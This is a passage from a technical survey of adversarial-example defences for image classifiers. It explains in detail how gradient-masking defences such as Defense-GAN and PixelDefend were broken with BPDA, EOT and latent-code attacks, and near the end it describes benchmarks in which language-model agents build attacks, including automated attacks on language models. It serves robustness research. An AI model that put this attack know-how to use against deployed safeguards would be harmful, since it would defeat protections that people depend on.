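| A | 93.1% | 98.8% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| B | 90.6% | 95.6% | 49.4% | 62.9% |
| C | 93.6% | 98.9% | 52.9% | 89.6% |
| D | 92.7% | 98.0% | 57.8% | 87.5% |

In every row, the white-box attack did less damage than the black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knew far more. A white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so the true white-box accuracy can't be higher than the black-box figure. For classifier A on Fashion-MNIST, the reported white-box accuracy of 87.9% is therefore too high by at least 29 percentage points. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks among the signs that a defence is hiding its gradients.

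The Carlini-Wagner results also suggest that unrolling the loop had broken the gradient. The attack can change an image by any amount, so a working version should succeed on every image, if necessary by turning a picture of a 4 into a picture of a 9. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, it fooled the most vulnerable defended model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

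The attack was also weak. It ran for only 100 steps and used a fixed constant $c$ instead of searching for the best one. On MNIST, the undefended classifiers A and C still had accuracies of 14.1% and 12.6% under this attack.

Samangouei and colleagues cited a rise in classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM, from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200, as further evidence that the search loop protects the classifier. Better reconstruction could account for the whole gain, because longer searches also improve the reconstructions of clean images. In the experiment on the number of steps, a different classifier's accuracy on clean MNIST digits rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range.

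Proving that an attacker cannot compute the gradient would not prove that the defence is robust. Once the starting codes are fixed, the generator, the search and the classifier together assign a label to every image. Whether a small change to an image alters its label depends only on this assignment, not on how an attacker would find the change. In the two-pixel example, suppose the classifier calls an image bright if its pixels average more than 0.55. The image $(0.7, 0.5)$ then has an adversarial example at $(0.6, 0.4)$, even if the attacker cannot compute any derivatives.

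Security often depends on how much computation an attack needs. Encryption, for example, protects a message only because finding the key would take too long. But encryption relies on problems that have resisted decades of attempts to solve them efficiently, whereas the argument for Defense-GAN covers only one way of computing a gradient. An attacker could use an approximate gradient, a substitute model or a search that needs no gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also objects to counting a modest increase in computation as protection, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

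Later attacks cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55% in 2018 and 3% in 2019. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu extracted a usable gradient from the search for the nearest image by working backwards through its steps.

### Cowboy: adding the discriminator's score

Defense-GAN discards the discriminator after training. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) introduces Cowboy, a method that keeps the discriminator to detect adversarial images and to guide the projection.

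Cowboy detects adversarial images by scoring every image with the discriminator and flagging those that score below a threshold. The defender can set the threshold by running any attack on the classifier and averaging the scores of the resulting images. Santhanam and Grnarova found that adversarial images scored consistently lower than real ones on all four of their datasets, although the discriminator had not been trained on any adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, some real images with patches and odd artefacts also scored low.

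To clean an image, Cowboy minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

The first term is Defense-GAN's reconstruction error, and the second penalises generated images that the discriminator classifies as fake. A larger $\sigma$ gives more weight to realism relative to matching the input accurately. Santhanam and Grnarova derive the formula by treating closeness to the input and realism as independent events and multiplying their probabilities.

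This assumes that the discriminator's score measures how realistic an image is, which is doubtful. In an ideally trained GAN, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so the second term would be constant and Cowboy would reduce to Defense-GAN. The second term can help only because real GANs are not trained to this ideal.

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The five attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), a version of it with momentum, and the virtual adversary method, which looks for the direction in which the classifier's output changes most. The table shows accuracy on two of the datasets without cleaning, after cleaning with Defense-GAN and after cleaning with Cowboy:

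| Attack | MNIST: none | Defense-GAN | Cowboy | CIFAR-10: none | Defense-GAN | Cowboy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 74% | 78% | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| PGD | 2% | 74% | 81% | 6% | 47% | 53% |
| Basic iterative | 2% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 38% | 47% |
| Momentum iterative | 3% | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Virtual adversary | 32% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 45% | 56% |

Across all four datasets, Cowboy did better than Defense-GAN in 18 of 20 comparisons and equally well in the other two. Some of this advantage may come from the number of steps, because a term that favours realistic images should help most when the search runs long enough to reproduce the noise. Both methods ran for 5,000 steps, far more than the 400 at which Defense-GAN did best on MNIST in its own tests, although different optimiser settings could make the two counts hard to compare.

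The gap between 81% and 15% on MNIST is hard to interpret because the two attacks are so similar. Cleaning images with Cowboy could also reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier got 50% of the images from the virtual adversary method right before cleaning, but only 34% afterwards.

All five attacks that Santhanam and Grnarova report targeted only the classifier, without taking the generator or the discriminator into account. But when they trained a small GAN on points from two clusters, its discriminator also gave high scores to regions with no data. An attacker who knew about Cowboy could look for such regions by adding the discriminator's score to the attack's loss, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with MagNet's detectors.

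## The 2018 attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN was one of several defences accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine of them, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and counted six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken.

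| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
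| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 0.015 ($L_\infty$) | 15% |

"Completely" slightly overstates the attacks' success, since PixelDefend kept 9% of its accuracy. The figures are for each defence alone, although three of the papers also combined theirs with adversarial training. The only two defences whose claims held up were forms of adversarial training. According to slides from the conference talk by Athalye and Carlini (2018), the researchers first reproduced the original claims against the papers' weaker attacks, then showed their own results to the papers' authors.

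### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence has no gradients that help an attacker. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training. When the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the result "obfuscated gradients". They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, but numerical errors can have the same effect. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network, so a gradient computed from one random run may differ greatly from the average. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times, each time on the previous output. The derivative is then a product of many factors. If there are 200 factors and each is 0.9, the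 product is less than a billionth.

Researchers have since identified other forms of gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites 2024 work on "imbalanced gradients", in which one term of the attacker's loss outweighs another and leads the search in a poor direction.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

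- One-step attacks such as FGSM do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For example, a larger budget should never make an attack less successful, because the attacker can reuse the perturbation that worked with a smaller one. Defense-GAN's own results showed the second and third signs. The designers of thermometer encoding claimed 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced it to 67%. The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a defence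 is sound, and the paper warns that the signs may not cover every case.

The third sign also appeared in work on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Its designers proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence, but argued that a detector based on it would be hard to evade. Their own adaptive attack never succeeded, even with no limit on the perturbation. The gradient led the search towards the image's current nearest neighbours, although a different set would have been a better target.

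Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past the detector by attacking the classifier alone until it was very confident in the wrong label. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015. The detector passed 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

### BPDA: replacing the derivative

The same researchers introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defence unchanged, but uses a simpler function's derivative when computing the gradient.

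Many defences first process the image with some function $g$ and then pass the result to a classifier $f$. Since $g$ is meant to clean the image without otherwise changing it, $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker can therefore treat $g$ as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and approximate the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ by

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

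In practice, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to change the uncleaned one.

Two functions can be close and still have very different derivatives. Rounding, for example, stays close to the identity, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The approximation works because rounding has an average slope of about 1 over longer distances, which an attack with many steps covers.

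Suppose a defence rounds each pixel of a two-pixel image to the nearest tenth, and the classifier then multiplies the two values and calls the image bright if the product exceeds 0.17. The image $(0.53, 0.42)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$, with a score of 0.20, so its label is "bright". The true gradient is zero, and an ordinary attack never moves. With BPDA, the gradient is that of the product at the rounded image, which is $(0.4, 0.5)$. Both numbers are positive, so the attacker darkens both pixels, here by 0.03 per step:

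| Step | Image | After rounding | Defended score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.53, 0.42) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.39) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.195 |
| 2 | (0.47, 0.36) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.169 |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.33) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.145 |

The first two steps seem to achieve nothing, and the third changes the label. The attacker must keep the real defence in the forward calculation, as the last column shows. An attacker who removed the rounding would stop after two steps, with a score just below 0.17, and submit an image that the defended classifier still labels bright. When the researchers used the approximation in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

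If a defence doesn't return something close to its input, the attacker needs a different approximation. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 in a ten-level version. Entry $k$ of $l$ is 1 if the pixel value $x$ exceeds $k/l$. For the backward pass, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced this jump with a slope:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

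(The paper says that rounding these numbers down recovers the encoding, but this would give only zeros; they should be rounded up.) The designers' own attack had left a network with thermometer encoding at 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to 1% with half the budget. Adversarial training against the designers' weaker attack had raised the claimed accuracy to 80%, but BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of adversarial training without the encoding.

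### EOT and reparameterisation

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced a year earlier, deals with stochastic gradients by averaging. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

and estimates the right-hand side from a number of random runs. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 5 in half of the runs and −3 in the other half. An attacker who looks at a single run moves the pixel the wrong way half the time, whereas the average of many runs is close to 1 and has the right sign.

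The attack on stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network, needed only ten runs per step. The defence's accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks.

Random resizing and padding enlarges an ImageNet photograph by a random amount and places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but an attacker using EOT only has to sample them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

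Breaking some defences required both methods. The input transformations in the table include cropping, JPEG compression, and "image quilting", which rebuilds a photograph from small patches of clean photographs. Quilting is random and has no useful derivative, so the attack averaged BPDA gradients over many runs. The strongest of these transformations had kept accuracy above 60%, but the attack reduced it to zero.

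Reparameterisation lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a defence's optimisation loop. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and then searches over $z$ instead of over images. Because the loop has no effect on these images, the attacker needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$. For a defence that projects images onto a generator's range, the generator is the natural choice for $h$.

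### PixelDefend

Of the defences in the case study, PixelDefend is the most similar to Defense-GAN. Its designers, Song and colleagues, argued that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions where natural images are improbable. PixelDefend therefore changes each incoming image into a more probable one nearby.

To measure probability, it uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product

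$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where each factor comes from a distribution over the 256 possible brightness levels. Ideally, the defence would find the most probable image within a set distance of the input, but there are far too many candidates. PixelDefend instead makes a greedy search, fixing one value at a time.

Suppose, for example, that a pixel has the value 120 and the defence may move it by up to 16 levels. If the model gives 112 the highest probability of all the values from 104 to 136, PixelDefend changes the pixel to 112. It then uses the changed image to predict the next value. It never revises an earlier choice, so it may pick a value that makes the rest of the image less probable. Unlike Defense-GAN, it cannot return a completely different picture, because no value moves by more than the limit.

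A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and PixelDefend's choice of each value depends on the previous ones. Song and colleagues therefore thought an attack through the whole procedure was impractical, because the gradients would vanish and the calculation would need too much computing power. They claimed 46% accuracy for an ordinary classifier with PixelDefend at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

BPDA makes this calculation unnecessary. PixelDefend can change each value only slightly, so its output is always close to its input, as the identity approximation requires. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the full greedy search in the forward pass and skipped it in the backward pass. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

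They used PixelCNN++, a later version of the model, because a trained copy was available. Their test therefore differs slightly from the original, but a better model of images seems unlikely to weaken the defence by 37 points.

### Defense-GAN with an ideal projection

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested Defense-GAN first in an idealised form and then as implemented. The idealised defence always finds the generated image closest to its input. An image that the generator can produce is its own closest match, so this defence would return it unchanged. The attacker therefore only needs an adversarial example that the generator can produce.

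To find one, they used reparameterisation with $h = G$ and minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

over the latent code $z$, where $\ell$ is small when the classifier assigns a wrong label. This is the Carlini-Wagner attack with the altered image restricted to the generator's range. The search starts from the code whose image is closest to $x$ and runs for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. The gradient passes through the generator only once per step, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

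The attack succeeded on every image. The mean $L_2$ length of the change was about 2.12, which is 46% more than the 1.45 for the same kind of classifier without a defence. Two randomly chosen MNIST digits are about 10 apart, so these changes are much too small to replace one digit with another.

Part of the 46% arises because the generator cannot reproduce a real digit exactly. Even the closest image it can generate is some distance from $x$, whether or not that image fools the classifier. The restriction to the generator's range is therefore even less of an obstacle than the 46% suggests.

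This result contradicts Defense-GAN's central hypothesis that the generator cannot reproduce what makes an image adversarial. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues independently found that Invert and Classify was vulnerable to the same attack.

### Why these examples fail on the real system

These adversarial examples did not work against the real Defense-GAN. Its search stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends near the best code but not at it. Defense-GAN therefore returns a slightly different image even when the input is already in the generator's range. As in the tests of APE-GAN, this change can be enough to move Carlini-Wagner examples back across the decision boundary.

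The two-pixel generator $G(z) = (z, z)$ from the description of Defense-GAN shows the effect. Suppose a classifier labels an image bright if its pixels average more than 0.55, and an attacker wants a darker image to be labelled bright. The image $(0.56, 0.56)$ is in the generator's range, so an ideal projection would return it unchanged and the attack would succeed. But a search that starts at $z = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 reaches only 0.516 after five steps, so the attack fails. If the attacker chooses $(0.60, 0.60)$ instead, the search reaches 0.553 and the attack succeeds.

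An attacker may thus be able to compensate for an imperfect search by going further past the boundary, though this requires a larger change. The paper doesn't report a test of this. A real search is also less predictable than the one in the example, because it starts from several random codes and can end at quite different images.

The table in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reflects both tests. It lists Defense-GAN at 55% accuracy, with a note that the principle behind the defence has 0% accuracy and that the best theoretical attack fails only because the real system is imperfect. The real system is therefore safer than the ideal one, for a reason its designers did not intend. The designers' own experiments had already suggested this, because accuracy under attack fell when the search ran for more than about 400 steps.

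### Defense-GAN as it really works

To test the working system, the researchers used BPDA as they had against PixelDefend. They ran the real search for the closest generated image on the forward pass, treated it as the identity on the backward pass, and penalised the $L_2$ length of the change. Accuracy fell to 55%. The main text gives the attack's success rate as 45%, which the appendix rounds to 50% at one point. The 45% probably includes some digits that Defense-GAN gets wrong without any attack, so the attack itself may have lowered accuracy by slightly less than 45 points.

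The identity is a much poorer approximation of Defense-GAN's projection than of PixelDefend. By the rough estimate made earlier for the one-pixel attack, the projection keeps only about 13% of the squared length of a random change to an MNIST digit. If an attacker treats the projection as the identity, most of the perturbation consists of changes that the defence removes. In the two-pixel example, if the classifier depends only on the first pixel, BPDA changes only that pixel, and the projection keeps half of the change. It would keep the whole change if both pixels were changed equally.

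The remaining 55% is therefore probably due largely to the crude approximation, and a different attack in 2019 reduced the figure to 3%.

### The size of the change

The paper gives 0.0051 as the largest distortion among the successful attacks on the working system. The meaning of this number depends on its units. In defining adversarial examples, the paper describes its $L_2$ measure as a "root-mean-square distortion normalized by the total number of pixels". This could mean the root-mean-square change, which is the $L_2$ length divided by the square root of the number of pixels (here 28), or the $L_2$ length divided by the number of pixels itself (784).

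The undefended classifier settles the question, because the paper gives its mean distortion both ways, as 0.0019 and as an ordinary length of 1.45. Dividing 1.45 by 784 gives 0.00185, which rounds to 0.0019, whereas dividing it by 28 gives 0.052. The result for the ideal projection confirms this. The paper gives it as 0.0027, and $0.0027 \times 784 / 1.45$ is 1.46, the reported increase. The largest change in the attack on the working system was therefore

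$$0.0051 \times 784 \approx 4.0$$

With the wrong divisor, the length would be 0.14, a tenth of the average length needed to fool the undefended classifier, and Defense-GAN would look worse than no defence. The correct length of 4.0 is considerable, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14 or turning 16 pixels from black to white. But it is less than half of 8.4, the length that the FGSM attacks in Defense-GAN's own tests could reach at their budget of 0.3.

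The figure of 4.0 is a maximum over the successful attacks, whereas 1.45 is a mean, so their ratio does not show that the defence makes the attacker's job 2.8 times harder. The mean for the successful attacks was presumably lower than 4.0, but it would leave out the digits on which the attack failed, which may need larger changes.

The new attack showed that the white-box accuracies of more than 90% that Samangouei and colleagues had reported on MNIST were far too high, but not that Defense-GAN was useless. If an undefended classifier fails at a mean distance of 1.45, it would presumably classify almost nothing correctly at 4.0, where Defense-GAN's accuracy was still 55%. In the conference slides, Athalye and Carlini wrote that they had broken Defense-GAN "only partially" and PGD adversarial training "not at all".

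Measuring how much protection remained would require the accuracy of both classifiers at a range of perturbation budgets. The paper plots such a curve for thermometer encoding but not for Defense-GAN.

### How to test a defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner end by advising that a defence come with a precise threat model, stating whether the attacker knows the design, the weights, the training data and the random choices, and whether the attacker may query the system. Designers may keep some of this secret, but in a convincing threat model the attacker should at least know the design and the training procedure and be able to submit queries. MagNet's gray-box attacker has this much knowledge. The attackers in the APE-GAN and Cowboy tests do not, because they ignore the repair step.

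The claim should also be specific enough for others to test. The paper's example of such a claim is 90% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Releasing the code and trained model is perhaps the most useful way to make a claim testable, but only four of the nine defences had complete code available at the time.

The most important requirement is an adaptive attack on the final version of the defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack designed for the new version, much as a classifier needs to be tested on images that were not used to develop it.

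When researchers run several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of the images, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone would give an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who tried both would reduce it to 40%.

In separate slides, Athalye and Carlini (2018) add that researchers should not rely on FGSM alone, should use more than 100 and perhaps more than 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and should check that this is enough. Researchers should also plot accuracy against perturbation size and try gradient-free attacks. By these standards, the Carlini-Wagner test in the Defense-GAN paper was inadequate.

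Following these rules takes a lot of work, and designers have little incentive to find the attack that defeats their own method. Critics have an easier task, because they need only one successful attack, whereas a designer has to show that none exists. Yet breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research result, so critics tend to wait until they can break eight or ten at once.

### AI agents as attackers

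This work would take much less effort if an AI agent could design adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can do so. They started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 46 papers and 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, with code rewritten to be easy to analyse. The collection includes MagNet but not PixelDefend or Defense-GAN.

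The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within the customary $L_\infty$ budgets. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on clean images. This is a lower bar than a complete break, but the attack on Defense-GAN's working system would narrowly have missed it. (Its budget was also of a different kind.)

The agents had some help from Carlini and colleagues. When the researchers gave a model only the code and asked for an attack, it never succeeded. With up to 30 rounds of debugging, the best model broke three defences. They then divided the task into four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend this to PGD. Of the 51 real implementations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11.

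The agents had particular trouble with obfuscated gradients. In one case, a model wrote a replacement gradient for a step that had no derivative, as BPDA requires, but the replacement just returned the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but did not lead to adversarial examples, the model never found a correct fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

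MagNet was easier to attack. Its accuracy was 71.1% without an attack, and every agent that produced a working attack reduced it to 0.4% or less. None of the agents made progress against a 2021 purifier that uses a score-based generative model, which is closely related to diffusion models.

The final version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Success on the tidy code of the exercises is a poor predictor of success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real defences.

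These scores date from July 2025, and language models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so current agents would probably break more of the defences. Some of the successes may be weak evidence about the original defences, because the benchmark's implementations can differ from them or use poor settings. The models may also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving them the relevant attack paper did not help much.

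Researchers have since moved on to attacking language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, implemented and tested new white-box attack algorithms without human help, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated attack.

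## The 2019 attack through latent codes, and the classifier trained on it

Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST in the 2018 tests, and Carlini presented breaking it completely as an open challenge in the conference talk. Jalal and colleagues did so in the July 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, reducing accuracy to 3%. Their attack searches the latent codes for an image that the classifier still gets wrong after the projection has altered it slightly. It does not compute a gradient through the projection. They also used a related attack to train an MNIST classifier, which they called the most robust one known, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for the attack on Defense-GAN.

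### A bound on pairs of generated images

The attack grew out of Invert and Classify. Given an image $x$, this procedure runs gradient descent on a latent code $z$ to bring $G(z)$ close to $x$. If $G(z)$ is still a distance of $\eta$ or more from $x$, the procedure rejects the image. Otherwise it passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. Without the rejection step, the procedure is essentially Defense-GAN.

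To fool the procedure, an attacker needs a real image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ apart, that both pass the distance check but end up with different labels. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes that the procedure finds for them. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ is no longer than the route through $x$ and $x'$:

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \|G(z)-x\| + \|x-x'\| + \|x'-G(z')\| \le \eta + \varepsilon + \eta = 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

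Every successful attack therefore implies a pair of generated images, at most $2\eta+\varepsilon$ apart, to which the classifier gives different labels. The "overpowered attack" looks for such pairs directly:

$$\max_{z,z'} \; L\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\| \le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities, and $L$ is a loss, such as cross-entropy, that is large when the two outputs disagree.

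The derivation assumes only that both reconstructions passed the distance check, not that they were the closest images the generator could make, so it still holds when gradient descent stops too early or ends in the wrong place. The attacker can in effect choose where the defence's search ends, which is why Jalal and colleagues called the attack overpowered. If even this attacker cannot find a pair with clearly different outputs, no real attack can change the output much, however badly the projection works.

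The reverse does not hold, because a pair need not lie near any real image. The bound can also be much looser than necessary. With the two-pixel generator $G(z) = (z, z)$, an exact projection never moves two images further apart, so a change of length 0.15 to an image shifts its reconstruction by at most 0.15. But if $\eta$ is also 0.15, the overpowered attack may use pairs that are 0.45 apart.

### The version that starts from a test image

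An attacker facing Defense-GAN cannot choose both images, because one of them is a given test digit $x$ with a true label $\ell$. Jalal and colleagues therefore searched for a single code, whose image they then submitted to the defence:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|}\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|}{784} \le 0.0051$$

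The loss is a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss, $\mathcal{L}(u) = \max_{i\neq\ell} Z(u)_i - Z(u)_\ell$, which is positive when the classifier gives $u$ a wrong label. The vector $\tau$ is random noise rescaled to length $\sigma$. The limit of 0.0051 comes from the 2018 attack and corresponds to an $L_2$ length of about 4.0.

The program first finds the code whose image is closest to $x$, just as Defense-GAN would, and starts from there. At each step, it adds 100 different noise vectors to $G(z)$ and sums the resulting losses. To this sum it adds the term

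$$\lambda\left(0.0051 - \frac{\|G(z)-x\|}{784}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the program adjusts to enforce the distance limit. It changes $z$ to increase the total and $\lambda$ to decrease it. While the image is within the limit, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ falls, so the classifier's loss dominates the search. If the image goes beyond the limit, the bracket turns negative and $\lambda$ rises, until the penalty pulls the image back. The weight starts at 1,000, and the step size for it is 10,000, so an image that exceeds the limit by 0.001 (a length of about 0.8) raises it by 10 per step. (An appendix gives the starting value as −1,000, which would reward distance unless the code reverses the sign.)

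The program repeats the search several times and keeps the result with the highest average loss. The repeats all start from the same code, so they differ only in the noise.

### Why the noise helps

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attack that stayed within the generator's range failed on the real Defense-GAN because the projection slightly altered the adversarial images. Averaging over noise, as in EOT, favours images that still fool the classifier after a small change.

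Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 3, but small changes bring it to −4 half the time and to 2 otherwise, for an average of −1. A second candidate has a loss of 1, which small changes barely affect. Without noise, the attack would choose the first image, and Defense-GAN would restore the correct label about half the time. With noise, it chooses the second, which should still be misclassified after the projection.

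Random noise only roughly imitates the projection's errors, because it mostly points out of the generator's range, whereas Defense-GAN always returns another generated image. The new attack's objective may matter as much as the noise. The 2018 attack minimised the distance to $x$, so it tended to stop just past the decision boundary, after a mean change of 2.12, while the new one maximises the loss and can use the full 4.0. Where the logits are nearly linear, the noise cancels out on average and only this extra margin helps. Jalal and colleagues report no run without noise, so their results do not separate the two effects.

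### Accuracy of 3% and 5%

Jalal and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with two settings. The first followed the 2018 test, with 20,000 projection steps and 20 random starts. With a noise length of 0.5, the attack fooled the defence on 97% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

The second setting used the 200 steps and 10 starts of the original Defense-GAN paper. Reconstructions from such a short search vary noticeably between runs, so the attack used six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 on each image. Accuracy fell to 5%. According to *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020), a digit counted as correctly classified only if the classifier was right at every noise length. This is reasonable if the attacker may submit several images, but it also gives a randomised defence several chances to make a mistake.

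The inaccurate search thus provided very little of the protection that the 2018 results seemed to show. The comparison with the earlier 55% is also fair in terms of distortion budget. Jalal and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the average distortion in the 2018 attack, which would make their own limit stricter, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives it as the maximum.

An undefended classifier would perform the same at this budget. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) reduced an ordinary MNIST network to 0.2% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2.0 and to zero at 2.5. Jalal and colleagues report no results for Defense-GAN at lower budgets, so it may still help against smaller changes.

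### When the digit itself changes

Morlock and Wang object that some of these images may not be adversarial examples. An attack through latent codes changes the shape of the digit instead of adding noise, and in one case they show, a change of length 3.82 makes a person see a different digit. A classifier that then outputs the new digit is arguably right.

The objection is plausible at this budget. A change of length 4.0 can turn 16 pixels from black to white, and a stroke six pixels long and two wide, which might close the top of a 4 and make it a 9, needs only 12. Neither paper reports asking people to label the altered digits, so it is unknown how many of the 97% became a different digit. The objection is weaker against the 2018 attack on an ideal projection, which made much smaller changes. The generator's range therefore very probably contains real adversarial examples, even if the 3%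 somewhat understates Defense-GAN's accuracy.

Morlock and Wang also used the attack on Defense-VAE, which is similar to Defense-GAN but faster. Defense-VAE repairs each image in a single pass through a variational autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. Its accuracy was 96% to 98% under FGSM, PGD and similar attacks, but 33.5% under the attack through latent codes.

Morlock and Wang had designed three variants of Defense-VAE that separate the digits more clearly in latent space or train the autoencoder to produce images that the classifier labels correctly. All three did better than the original against the standard attacks, but slightly worse against the latent-code attack, with accuracies of 27.3% to 32.9%. They suggest that accuracy may have dropped because the attack turned more digits into other digits in these variants, but they call this conjecture.

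### Training a classifier on the pairs

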